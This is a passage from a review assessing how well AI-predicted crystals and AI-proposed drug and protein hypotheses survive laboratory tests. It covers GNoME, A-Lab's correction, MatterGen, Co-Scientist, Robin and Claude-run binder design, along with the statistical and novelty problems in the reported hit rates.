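where ΔE is the energy advantage of the ordered version per atom, f is the fraction of atoms in shared positions, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. With an advantage of 20 meV and half the atoms in shared positions, T is about 670 kelvin, or 400 °C. Chemists often heat their samples to 1,000 °C. The ordered crystal might be stable at room temperature and still never form, because the atoms in a cooled solid move too slowly to sort themselves out.

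Disorder also makes some known compounds look new. Chemists may have reported the disordered version of a predicted crystal decades ago. No database of known compounds contains the ordered version, but a laboratory that tries to make it gets the disordered one.

A stable compound may also be impractical to make, because its ingredients can first form something else and then stop reacting. And a low energy isn't evidence that a compound stores charge, conducts electricity or has any other useful property.

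Even so, the hull is a fair filter. Prein and colleagues used database records of which compounds chemists had made to test a rule that accepts everything within 50 meV of the hull. The rule accepted 80% of the compounds that had been made and roughly 27% of those with no record of being made, a figure calculated from their published results and the make-up of their data. Some compounds in the second group may be possible to make, so the real error rate could be lower than 27%. These rates are close to those of the filter in the earlier example, which passed 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones.

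### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, used neural networks to pick out promising crystals and density functional theory to check them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures below the convex hull as it stood before GNoME. Only about 380,000 were on the final hull, because many of the new structures were unstable relative to other new ones. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals.

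Google DeepMind (2023) announced that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Dividing 736 by the 380,000 predicted crystals gives 0.2%, but that counts every untested crystal as a failure. The 736 successes don't prove that the predictions are reliable either, because laboratories rarely publish failed attempts. These laboratories also chose what to make for their own reasons, and probably favoured compounds that looked easy.

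Dividing the 736 by the number of all new crystals that laboratories made in the same period would be more informative, because it would show what share of them GNoME had predicted. But a system could do well on that measure by predicting almost everything.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked for predictions that were new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience. They had several objections:

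- More than 41,000 of the 384,870 listed compounds, about 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium.
- Some formulas are chemically implausible. One proposed fluoride, TbSmF₃₀, has so much fluorine that part of it sits in the crystal as separate fluorine molecules.
- Many predictions assign nearly identical elements to separate positions. Terbium and samarium, for example, would almost certainly mix at random.
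- Nobody had shown that any of the compounds was useful, so they were "proposed compounds" rather than materials.

The symmetry of the predicted crystals suggests that false ordering is widespread. False ordering puts similar atoms in separate positions, which makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for about a third of the structures. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

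Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten compounds at random and found a known counterpart for all ten, usually a more symmetrical one. Ten is a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if fewer than about 70% of the list had counterparts. But a counterpart isn't always the same compound. One of the ten had new elements in a well-known structure, which they called impressive. They thought the underlying approach was sound and expected the list to contain some striking compounds, but hadn't found one yet.

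Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a formal reply. In a 2024 slide presentation, Aykol, one of GNoME's developers, cited work by Miura and colleagues under the heading "GNoME Database Enables Efficient Synthesis of New Materials". This example supports the claim that someone finds the list useful, but it doesn't resolve the objection about disorder.

### A-Lab and its correction

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tries to make predicted compounds without human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. All the targets were on the convex hull or within 10 meV of it.

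The robots mixed and heated powders, then measured them with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Two machine-learning models, trained on known structures, estimated which compounds a sample contained and in what proportions. The system had no measured patterns for the targets, so the researchers simulated those patterns from the computed structures. A program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target made up less than half the sample, the system tried another recipe.

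Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials. They covered 43 compounds, including two that had needed human help. The target reportedly made up most of the sample for 36 of these, and they found at least one of the following problems in 35 of the 36.

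| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Disorder can lead researchers to mistake a known material for a new one, as with Mg₃NiO₄. If magnesium and nickel had separate positions, as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak, and it fitted a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other compounds appeared to be known relatives of the pigment Naples yellow. Some of these contained elements that scatter X-rays almost equally, so the pattern would look nearly the same with or without the predicted order.

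Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they didn't claim that their fits were definitive. But they made a good argument that there is no reason to announce a new compound if known ones adequately explain the pattern.

Szymanski and colleagues responded in a 2026 *Author Correction*. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and explained that the compounds were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that was in the training data, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 successes and called four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 compounds as in the table.

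The two groups disagree less about disorder than it seems, because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. But they disagree about the quality of the evidence. Leeman and colleagues found half of the fits too poor to rely on, whereas the new analysis found that 36 patterns made sense only if the target was present. The new analysis has the advantage of using the original data, and reviewers checked it, but it doesn't support the earlier claim that the compounds were new to science.

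The corrected rate of 63% (36 of 57) therefore measures how often A-Lab could make a compound whose recipe it hadn't seen. This is still an achievement, because only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried produced their targets. Of the 17 targets it failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers saw no clear relation between a target's computed stability and whether A-Lab made it.

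A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* If people have to recheck each X-ray pattern by hand, the rechecking will probably become the slowest step.

### MatterGen's test compound

Microsoft's MatterGen, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, generates crystals with requested properties instead of screening a list. To test it, the researchers asked for a crystal with a bulk modulus (resistance to compression from all sides) of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed compounds, TaCr₂O₆, and Microsoft reports a measured value of 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. The researchers acknowledged that the sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions.

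In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound was already known. Chemists reported a disordered oxide of tantalum and chromium in 1971, and MatterGen's training data included it. Tantalum makes up half of the metal atoms in the known compound and a third in the predicted one. Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray pattern and estimated that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, slightly closer to the known compound. The original fit had treated the atoms as still, which is physically impossible and distorted the estimate. Juelsholt concedes that the new figure could also be wrong because instrument details are missing.

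MatterGen's developers had compared its predictions with known crystals but missed this match. The predicted crystal has the same framework as the known one, but its ordered pattern repeats over a length three times that of the known one's, so a program classifies the two as different.

Nobody had reported MatterGen's exact composition, but tantalum and chromium can mix in continuously varying proportions, so there are endless unreported compositions. Juelsholt accepts that a new one can matter if it has better properties. This one didn't, since the known compound, which dates from 1971, has a bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, closer to the target of 200.

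One compound isn't enough to estimate how often MatterGen's predictions repeat known crystals. Juelsholt found no other clear cases among the published predictions, except for some iron oxides that MatterGen's developers had already said were probably ordered versions of disordered compounds.

### Studies that count the failures

Prein and colleagues trained a model to predict whether chemists could make a compound, and applied it to 4.4 million computed structures, including GNoME's. They tried to make 24 of the most promising. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, so the researchers couldn't examine them. Seven of the other 16 contained the intended compound, a success rate of 44%. The rate for all 24 attempts could be from 29%, if none of the eight unexamined samples contained the intended compound, to 63%, if all of them did.

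The researchers had tried to exclude known compounds by using a language model with web search and then having experts check, but most of the seven were already known. The one that appears to be completely new, a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, made up only 3.3% of its sample.

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) report a stricter test. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds listed on or near the hull in the Materials Project and two similar databases, by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. These databases contain both conventional and AI-assisted calculations, so the study tests the hull as a criterion more than any particular AI system.

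Eight of the 34 formed an ordered compound with the intended composition, though two of these had a different structure from the one with the lowest computed energy. Ten formed a disordered version of the prediction and one formed another disordered mixture. Eleven separated into several other compounds, and the researchers couldn't identify what formed in the remaining four. Chemists had already reported three of the eight successes. Two more were borderline, because earlier work had listed the composition or found the same structure at a different composition. The other three were clearly new, or 9% of attempts. With so few attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 2% to 24%.

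Di Gianluca and colleagues also review older tests, two of which appear in the table below with the newer ones.

| Test | Targets | Attempts | Target made | Clearly new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues, 2015 | One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues, 2016 | Sulfides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, as corrected | Mostly oxides and phosphates | 57 | 36, including partly disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
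| Prein and colleagues | Oxides that a model rated easy to make | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Metallic and related compounds | 34 | 8 | 3 |

The rates vary too much for any one to apply to AI-predicted materials in general. The best result came from a narrow search in a family that chemists understood well. Gautier and colleagues computed the competing compounds for each system themselves, and the compounds they obtained in pure form were at least 130 meV below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight that formed in the 2026 study.

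Small margins are unreliable partly because the databases give different values. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. For two compounds of titanium and platinum, the values in two databases differed by about 100 meV per atom.

### Have the checks improved?

Checks for disorder have improved. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula alone. Of the 14 targets it rated more likely than not to be disordered, none formed as predicted and nine produced a disordered version. The researchers then combined three criteria: a disorder estimate below 20%, a position below the hull in one of the databases, and a computed structure whose atoms return to their places after a small push. Eight of the 11 targets that met all three criteria formed, compared with none of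 the other 23.

This looks like a very good filter, but the researchers chose the criteria after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new compounds. It also predicts only whether a compound will form, not whether it is new, and three of the eight were already known. Ordinary X-ray measurements can't always confirm the outcome, either. Iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that the extra peaks from ordering them would have at most 0.04% of the strongest peak's intensity. The predicted order might have been present in three of the ten targets listed as disordered.

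Novelty checks have improved less in practice, although better tools exist. Widdowson and Kurlin (2025), in *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, compared crystals by the geometry of their atoms and found close matches for all 43 A-Lab compounds within seconds. A chemist still has to judge each match, because crystals with similar geometry can be different compounds, for example when indium replaces gallium in a known structure.

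Databases of known compounds also omit or mislabel some compounds. The Materials Project listed YSnCu as theoretical, although chemists had already made it. Di Gianluca and colleagues discovered this only when they searched the literature after making the compound themselves. The same search turned up a 1974 paper in Russian that gave the composition of YCoSi₃, another compound they had made, but not its structure.

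## How do AI-proposed biomedical hypotheses fare in the laboratory?

Chemists who tried to make predicted crystals had very different success rates, depending on which compounds they attempted and what they counted as a success. Success rates for AI-proposed drugs vary in the same way. A hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that pass a stated test, means little unless we also know how many candidates the system proposed, who chose which ones to test, and what the laboratory compared them with.

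Nearly all the results so far come from cells in dishes, and most drugs that work there later fail in animals or people.

### Twelve drug pairs for breast cancer

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older language model, for pairs of affordable drugs that might work together against breast cancer. It proposed 12 pairs, all made up of drugs for other conditions. The researchers tested all 12 without having an expert remove the weak ones first. They found none of the pairs in the cancer literature, though other laboratories had already tried several of the drugs individually.

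The tests used breast cancer cells called MCF7, with non-cancerous breast cells for comparison. The main score measured how much a pair added to the better of its two drugs:

score = average over doses of (effect of the pair − effect of the better drug alone)

The effect is the percentage by which a treatment reduces cell viability. If the better drug alone reduces viability by 40% and the two drugs together reduce it by 45%, the score at that dose is 5.

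GPT-4 also chose the controls. The positive controls were two pairs of standard breast cancer drugs, and the negative controls were two pairs that it predicted would do nothing.

| Pair | Role | Score on cancer cells |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole + atenolol | Proposed | 4.83 |
| Simvastatin + disulfiram | Proposed | 3.29 |
| Dipyridamole + mebendazole | Proposed | 2.49 |
| Doxorubicin + cyclophosphamide | Positive control | 1.02 |
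| Furosemide + mebendazole | Proposed | 0.72 |
| Disulfiram + hydroxychloroquine | Proposed | 0.60 |
| Seven other pairs | Proposed | −1.36 to −4.84 |
| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Two other pairs | Negative controls | −3.85 and −9.25 |

Three of the 12 proposed pairs beat both positive controls, but the controls were weak. One control, fulvestrant with palbociclib, scored below zero, and nine of the 12 proposed pairs beat it. The other combined doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, which could hardly have added much because it does little in a dish until the liver has activated it. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves. By the usual convention for this score, only values above 10 indicate likely synergy, and all 12 pairs scored well below that.

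A pair can also score high without killing many cancer cells. Doxorubicin alone halved the viability of the MCF7 cells at about 0.3 micromolar. Neither itraconazole nor atenolol did so even at 25 micromolar, the highest dose. Their pair could therefore outscore a standard treatment while being much less toxic to the cancer.

For the second round, the researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and allowed it to use drugs from the positive controls. It proposed four new pairs, and three scored above zero, compared with five of the first 12. A difference at least this large in favour of the second round would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The first round's result of three out of 12 used a different standard, so it is not comparable with the second round's three out of four.

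The researchers also retested three pairs from the first round, and all three scored above zero again. Simvastatin with disulfiram rose to 4.75, while dipyridamole with mebendazole fell to 1.10, about level with the better positive control. They didn't retest the best pair from the first round, itraconazole with atenolol. When they asked GPT-4 for a third set, one of the three pairs it suggested had already failed in the first round.

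### A winning pair with a false mechanism

GPT-4's rationale for the winning pair was that itraconazole disrupts cell membranes. Itraconazole does this in fungi by blocking production of ergosterol, which is part of their membranes. Human cells don't make ergosterol. GPT-4 stated this correctly when the researchers asked, but its proposal had still used the false mechanism. It gave the same rationale for itraconazole with acarbose, a pair that scored −1.36.

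Another explanation was that cimetidine would help disulfiram by reducing stomach acid, which is irrelevant to cells in a dish. That pair scored −3.06.

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues see a use for hallucinated hypotheses but not for hallucinated facts, and GPT-4 supplied both in the winning drug pair. The pair passed its first test, although the mechanism GPT-4 gave for it was confabulated. The result doesn't show that the false mechanism helped, since the study had no comparison group of pairs chosen without a false mechanism. The researchers also have no explanation for why the pair did well, if the effect is real.

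### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist searched for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues included this work in their May 2026 paper in *Nature*. Experts reportedly chose five of the 30 drugs Co-Scientist proposed, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

The 60% hit rate reflects both the system's proposals and the experts' choice of which five drugs to test. If 18 of the 30 proposed drugs would have worked, a random five would have included three on average, so the experts' choice would have added nothing. If only six would have worked, a random five would have included one on average, and the experts' choice would have mattered a great deal. With only five tests, the underlying hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

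A drug that inhibits leukaemia cells in a dish may still be a poor treatment. In a small trial published in 2019, few leukaemia patients responded to binimetinib, a melanoma drug that Co-Scientist later proposed as a candidate. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

### Two accounts of the liver experiment

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes a test of five drugs. Two of the three drugs Co-Scientist picked blocked fibrosis, but neither of the two Peltz picked did.

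The scientific paper, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly different account. The researchers asked Co-Scientist about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Peltz chose two other targets of the same general type, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

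The two accounts agree if "drug" means a type of drug. The laboratory tested Co-Scientist's three targets with five compounds, three of them BRD4 inhibitors, and Peltz's two targets with one compound each.

| Target | Who chose it | Compounds tested | Compounds that reduced fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | 1 (vorinostat) | 1 |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | 3 | 3 |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | 1 | 0 |
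| EZH2 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | 1 | 0 |

Two of the three targets Co-Scientist suggested succeeded. Counting by compound gives four successes out of five, but this counts the BRD4 idea three times. A person had already narrowed the search to epigenomic targets before Co-Scientist suggested any.

Five targets are too few to show that Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz. If two of the five would have worked regardless of who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time.

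The controls were much better than in the breast cancer study. The researchers used small clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells and added a protein called TGFβ to cause scarring. Three drugs already known to reduce scarring did so here, which shows that the test could detect a real effect. But the researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scarring. Patients usually need a drug that halts or reverses existing scarring. The tissue also had no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

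Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, reduced by 91% the changes that TGFβ caused in the packing of the cells' DNA. Google DeepMind calls these changes "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". The 91% figure, the study's best known, is easily misread as a reduction in scarring itself. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced the same changes by only 43%, yet BRD4 inhibitors also blocked fibrosis.

### Were the liver drugs already known?

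Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well established as treatments that reduce fibrosis, so the result was nothing new. The paper partly supports this objection for vorinostat. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered the drug for liver fibrosis, but they cite earlier work in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active in a dish and reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents.

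Peltz replied that his own choices had more evidence behind them and still failed. For example, EZH2 inhibitors had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. This is a good reply to the suggestion that anyone could have picked the successful candidates from the literature. But it doesn't make the idea new, and a comparison with one scientist can't show how well other specialists would have chosen.

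A system could also do well on this kind of test by repeating established treatments. All three known drugs worked, so a system that proposed only those would have scored three out of three.

### Robin and the retina

Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a research organisation. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for drugs for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the centre of the retina slowly die. They described the system in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in May 2026.

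Robin first read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. An AI judge compared reports on how to test each mechanism and chose one involving the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina. These cells swallow and digest worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin suggested looking for drugs that increase this process. It then searched about 400 more papers and proposed 30 candidates.

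The AI judge ranked the 30 candidates, and the researchers tested the top five. They had designed the judge's instructions to match experts' preferences, and on average 7.25 of its top ten were also in the experts' top ten. Experts who saw the same pair of candidates twice made the same choice only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the judge.

Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. The beads glow only in acid, so they light up once a cell has swallowed them and moved them to its acidic digestive compartment. The test measured how many beads the cells took up, which may not match how well they clear real debris in an eye.

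In the first round, Y-27632 increased uptake. This drug blocks ROCK, an enzyme involved in the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed more candidates, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved as eye drops for glaucoma.

According to Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised uptake to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells. A human analyst found a 1.75-fold increase in the same experiment. Both analyses found an effect, but of very different sizes, probably because they differed in which cells they counted. The human analyst also subtracted background glow, but subtracting the same amount from both groups makes the ratio larger, so this can't explain the lower figure.

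Ghareeb and colleagues present the second round as evidence that Robin improves its hypotheses as it learns. But the laboratory used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, so ripasudil may have performed better because its concentration was five times as high. The researchers acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer treatment.

The number of candidates that failed is also unclear. The two rounds account for at most 16 compounds, counting both compounds in the one candidate that was a combination, but the preprint's list of materials contains 21.

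### What the RNA experiment added

After the first round, Robin recommended measuring RNA in cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes became more or less active. The main finding was a tripling in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. This is interesting because fatty deposits are a feature of macular degeneration, and researchers had already linked a related gene, ABCA4, to the disease.

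The experiment shows that ABCA1 activity rose along with bead uptake, but not that either caused the other. As Ghareeb and colleagues note, any treatment that makes cells swallow more might also raise ABCA1 activity. A more direct test would be to switch ABCA1 off and see whether Y-27632 still increases uptake. If it did, ABCA1 would not be necessary for the increase, though it might still help the cells get rid of fat afterwards.

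FutureHouse (2025) later added tests in retinal cells derived from human tissue. It also described another of Robin's ideas, increasing phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug called KL001. To FutureHouse's knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, so it may be a better example of novelty than ripasudil. However, doctors know much less about KL001, which nobody had given to people.

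### How new was the ripasudil idea?

According to the preprint's abstract, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but parts of the idea had already been published. Researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Others had shown that Y-27632 helps retinal pigment cells engulf more material, and Robin's search had found a paper reporting this in cells from human donors. An earlier study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had examined ripasudil in the same type of cell and mentioned macular degeneration.

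This doesn't refute the narrower claim in the preprint's discussion that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. But it does mean that the proposal was only a short step from what was already known. Clinical Laboratory International (2026) reports a similar comment from computational biologist Olivier Elemento, that the validated hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist largely recombine known facts.

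The developers partly accept this. They say in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that the discovery isn't a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed the complaint that the idea was "obvious in retrospect" because it means people find the idea plausible. He added that patients will benefit no matter how obvious the idea was.

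White is right that patients don't care who thought of a treatment first, but nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps people with this disease. Whether the idea was obvious does matter for judging Robin, because it affects how much Robin contributed. People who already know an answer tend to overestimate how easily they would have found it, so a fairer test would be to give the same papers to specialists who haven't heard of the result and see how many propose a ROCK inhibitor.

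### Brewer's yeast at Chalmers

Yeast grows quickly and cheaply, so a laboratory can test many more hypotheses on it than on human tissue. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines language models with Eve, a laboratory robot. The system proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its ideas. Ross King, who led the project, was also the senior researcher on the breast cancer study.

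*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the announcement, constrains the language models with formal logic. One program looks for patterns in known facts about yeast, and the language models have to write hypotheses that use fixed vocabularies and stay within what the robot can do. This should prevent some explanations like the looser ones GPT-4 gave for its drug pairs, because the system has to express each claim in terms that the laboratory can measure.

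The experiments supported two new interactions. Glutamate, a common amino acid, made the compound spermine slow the yeast's growth more than expected, and aminoadipate partly protected the yeast against formic acid. The system stores its hypotheses, experiments and results in one database, which is a good basis for counting failures. But Wik's announcement doesn't report how many hypotheses the system tested or how many failed, so we can't calculate a hit rate from it.

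### Why the hit rates aren't comparable

The table gives the funnels for the drug studies.

| Study | Proposed | Who chose what to test | Tested | Passed | What counted as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, round one | 12 pairs | Nobody, as all were tested | 12 | 3 | Beating both positive controls |
| Breast cancer, round two | 4 pairs | Nobody, as all were tested | 4 | 3 | Scoring above zero |
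| Leukaemia | 30 drugs | Experts | 5 | 3 | Inhibiting leukaemia cells |
| Liver fibrosis | 3 targets | Nobody, as all were tested | 3 | 2 | Reducing fibrosis in lab-grown tissue |
| Robin, round one | 30 candidates | AI judge | 5 | At least 1 | Increasing bead uptake |
| Robin, round two | Not stated | Not stated | 10 | At least 1 | Increasing bead uptake |

Co-Scientist's success rate on leukaemia (60%) is not directly comparable with GPT-4's first-round rate on breast cancer (25%). Experts had filtered the leukaemia drugs but not the drug pairs, and the criteria for success were different. A leukaemia drug only had to inhibit cells, while a pair of breast cancer drugs had to do better than either drug alone.

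Some tests are also easy to pass. In the breast cancer study, 12 of the 18 drugs in GPT-4's proposed pairs were toxic to the cancer cells when used singly, but only six were when the highest dose was excluded. At those lower doses, more of the drugs harmed the non-cancerous cells (eight) than the cancer cells (six).

Unpublished failures inflate the rates further. Suppose 20 laboratories each test five AI-proposed drugs, and every drug has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one laboratory sees three or more successes is about 70%. If one does, and only the luckiest laboratory publishes, readers will see a hit rate of at least 60%, three or more times the real rate.

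*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026), a review of such systems, describes the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". The successes show that AI systems can propose ideas that pass laboratory tests, but not how often those ideas pass or whether they pass more often than ideas from other sources.

### A fair test

To find out, a laboratory could choose one disease, one test and one list of available drugs, and then test three groups of equal size:

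- the AI system's top choices
- the choices of specialists who haven't seen the system's output
- drugs picked at random from the list

The random group would show how easy the test is. If 30% of random drugs pass, an AI hit rate of 30% is no better than picking drugs at random. The specialists' group would show whether the system improves on what the laboratory would have done without it. Adding a few of the system's low-ranked proposals would show whether its higher-ranked ones pass more often.

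Someone outside the laboratory should label the samples with codes so that the people running the test and those analysing the data don't know who chose which drug. The researchers should fix the doses, the method of analysis and the standard for passing beforehand. The method of analysis can change the result, as in Robin's experiment, where two reasonable analyses gave 7.5 and 1.75. The researchers should then publish every result, including the failures, and repeat the successes in a harder test.

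They would also need to measure novelty. Otherwise the system or the specialists could win by choosing drugs that already have strong evidence, like the three known drugs in the fibrosis study. One solution is to exclude every drug that earlier papers link to the disease. Another is to count those papers and compare drugs with similar counts.

The groups would have to be much larger than in the studies so far. With five drugs in each, three successes in one group and none in another could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 30% and 10%, a laboratory would need about 60 drugs in each group, or 180 across three groups. Clinical trials on that scale would be impossible, but cell tests are much cheaper. Robin's bead test uses 96-well plates, so 180 drugs with three wells each would fit on six plates, leaving 36 wells for controls.

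## Do AI-designed proteins and drugs hold up in harder tests?

Developers test drug candidates in stages that get slower and more expensive. A drug that works on cells in a dish still has most of this testing ahead of it.

| Test | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computed confidence | A program predicts that the molecule will fold or fit as designed | Whether the prediction is right |
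| Binding | The molecule attaches to its target in a laboratory test | Whether attaching changes what the target does |
| Activity in cells | The molecule has the intended effect on living cells | Whether it can reach those cells in a body without harming others |
| Animals | It works at a tolerable dose in a whole body | Whether people respond as the animals did |
| Phase 1 trial | A small group of people, often healthy volunteers, tolerates it | Whether it treats the disease |
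| Phase 2 trial | Dozens to hundreds of patients show signs of benefit | Whether the benefit is real and lasts |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients do better than on a placebo or another treatment | Rare harms and those that take years to appear |

A new drug usually depends on two hypotheses. The first is that the molecule will safely act on its target, for example by blocking a protein. The second is that this action will help patients. A drug can fail because the second hypothesis is false even when the first is true, and phase 2 trials are usually the first serious test of the second in people.

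### Choosing proteins by computed confidence

A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. To design one, researchers pick a patch on the target, then use one program to generate shapes that might fit it and another to find amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes. A structure-prediction network then uses the sequences of the binder and the target to predict how the two will fit together. Researchers keep the designs for which the network confidently predicts the intended fit.

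One common confidence score is pLDDT, which estimates how accurate each part of a predicted structure is. It is based on an accuracy measure that compares the distances between an amino acid and its neighbours in the predicted and real structures. The measure averages the percentages of those distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If the percentages are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the score is 77. The network has no real structure to compare with, so it predicts what the score would be.

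A high pLDDT suggests that the binder will fold as designed, but is only weak evidence that it will attach to the target. Designers therefore also use scores for the network's confidence in the predicted position of the two proteins relative to each other. Neither kind of score is a probability of binding.

Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Drug Discovery* that AlphaFold, the best-known structure predictor, often scores above 90 on well-structured proteins but predicts protein movement poorly. It also misplaces 7–20% of side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the main chain and make many of the contacts between a binder and its target. As with protein "hallucination", a search for high scores will also favour designs whose scores are mistakenly high.

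### Anthropic's binder campaign

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) reported a large test of such designs. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, ran publicly available design and prediction programs with almost no human help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design.

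When the models worked on many targets in one session, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Mythos Preview's bound their targets. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Focusing on a single target may have helped, but those runs were also allowed more processor time. They could use up to 2,500 hours per target, or 37,500 for all 15, while the multi-target session had 12,500 hours in total and left out two of the 15 targets.

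Anthropic compares these rates with the 10–15% typical of protein design campaigns, a figure it calculated from a public collection of results. This isn't a close comparison because hit rates vary so much between targets, from 0% to 90% in Anthropic's own campaign. A comparison on a single target is more informative. Mythos Preview's hit rate for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, was 40%, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an Adaptyv competition, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry. This still doesn't separate Claude's contribution from that of the programs it ran, which would require a comparison with experts using the same programs and the same amount of computing.

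The figure of 14 targets out of 15 sounds more impressive than the hit rates partly because each target had many attempts, 88 designs on average. If only one design in twenty worked, 88 independent designs would include at least one binder about 99% of the time.

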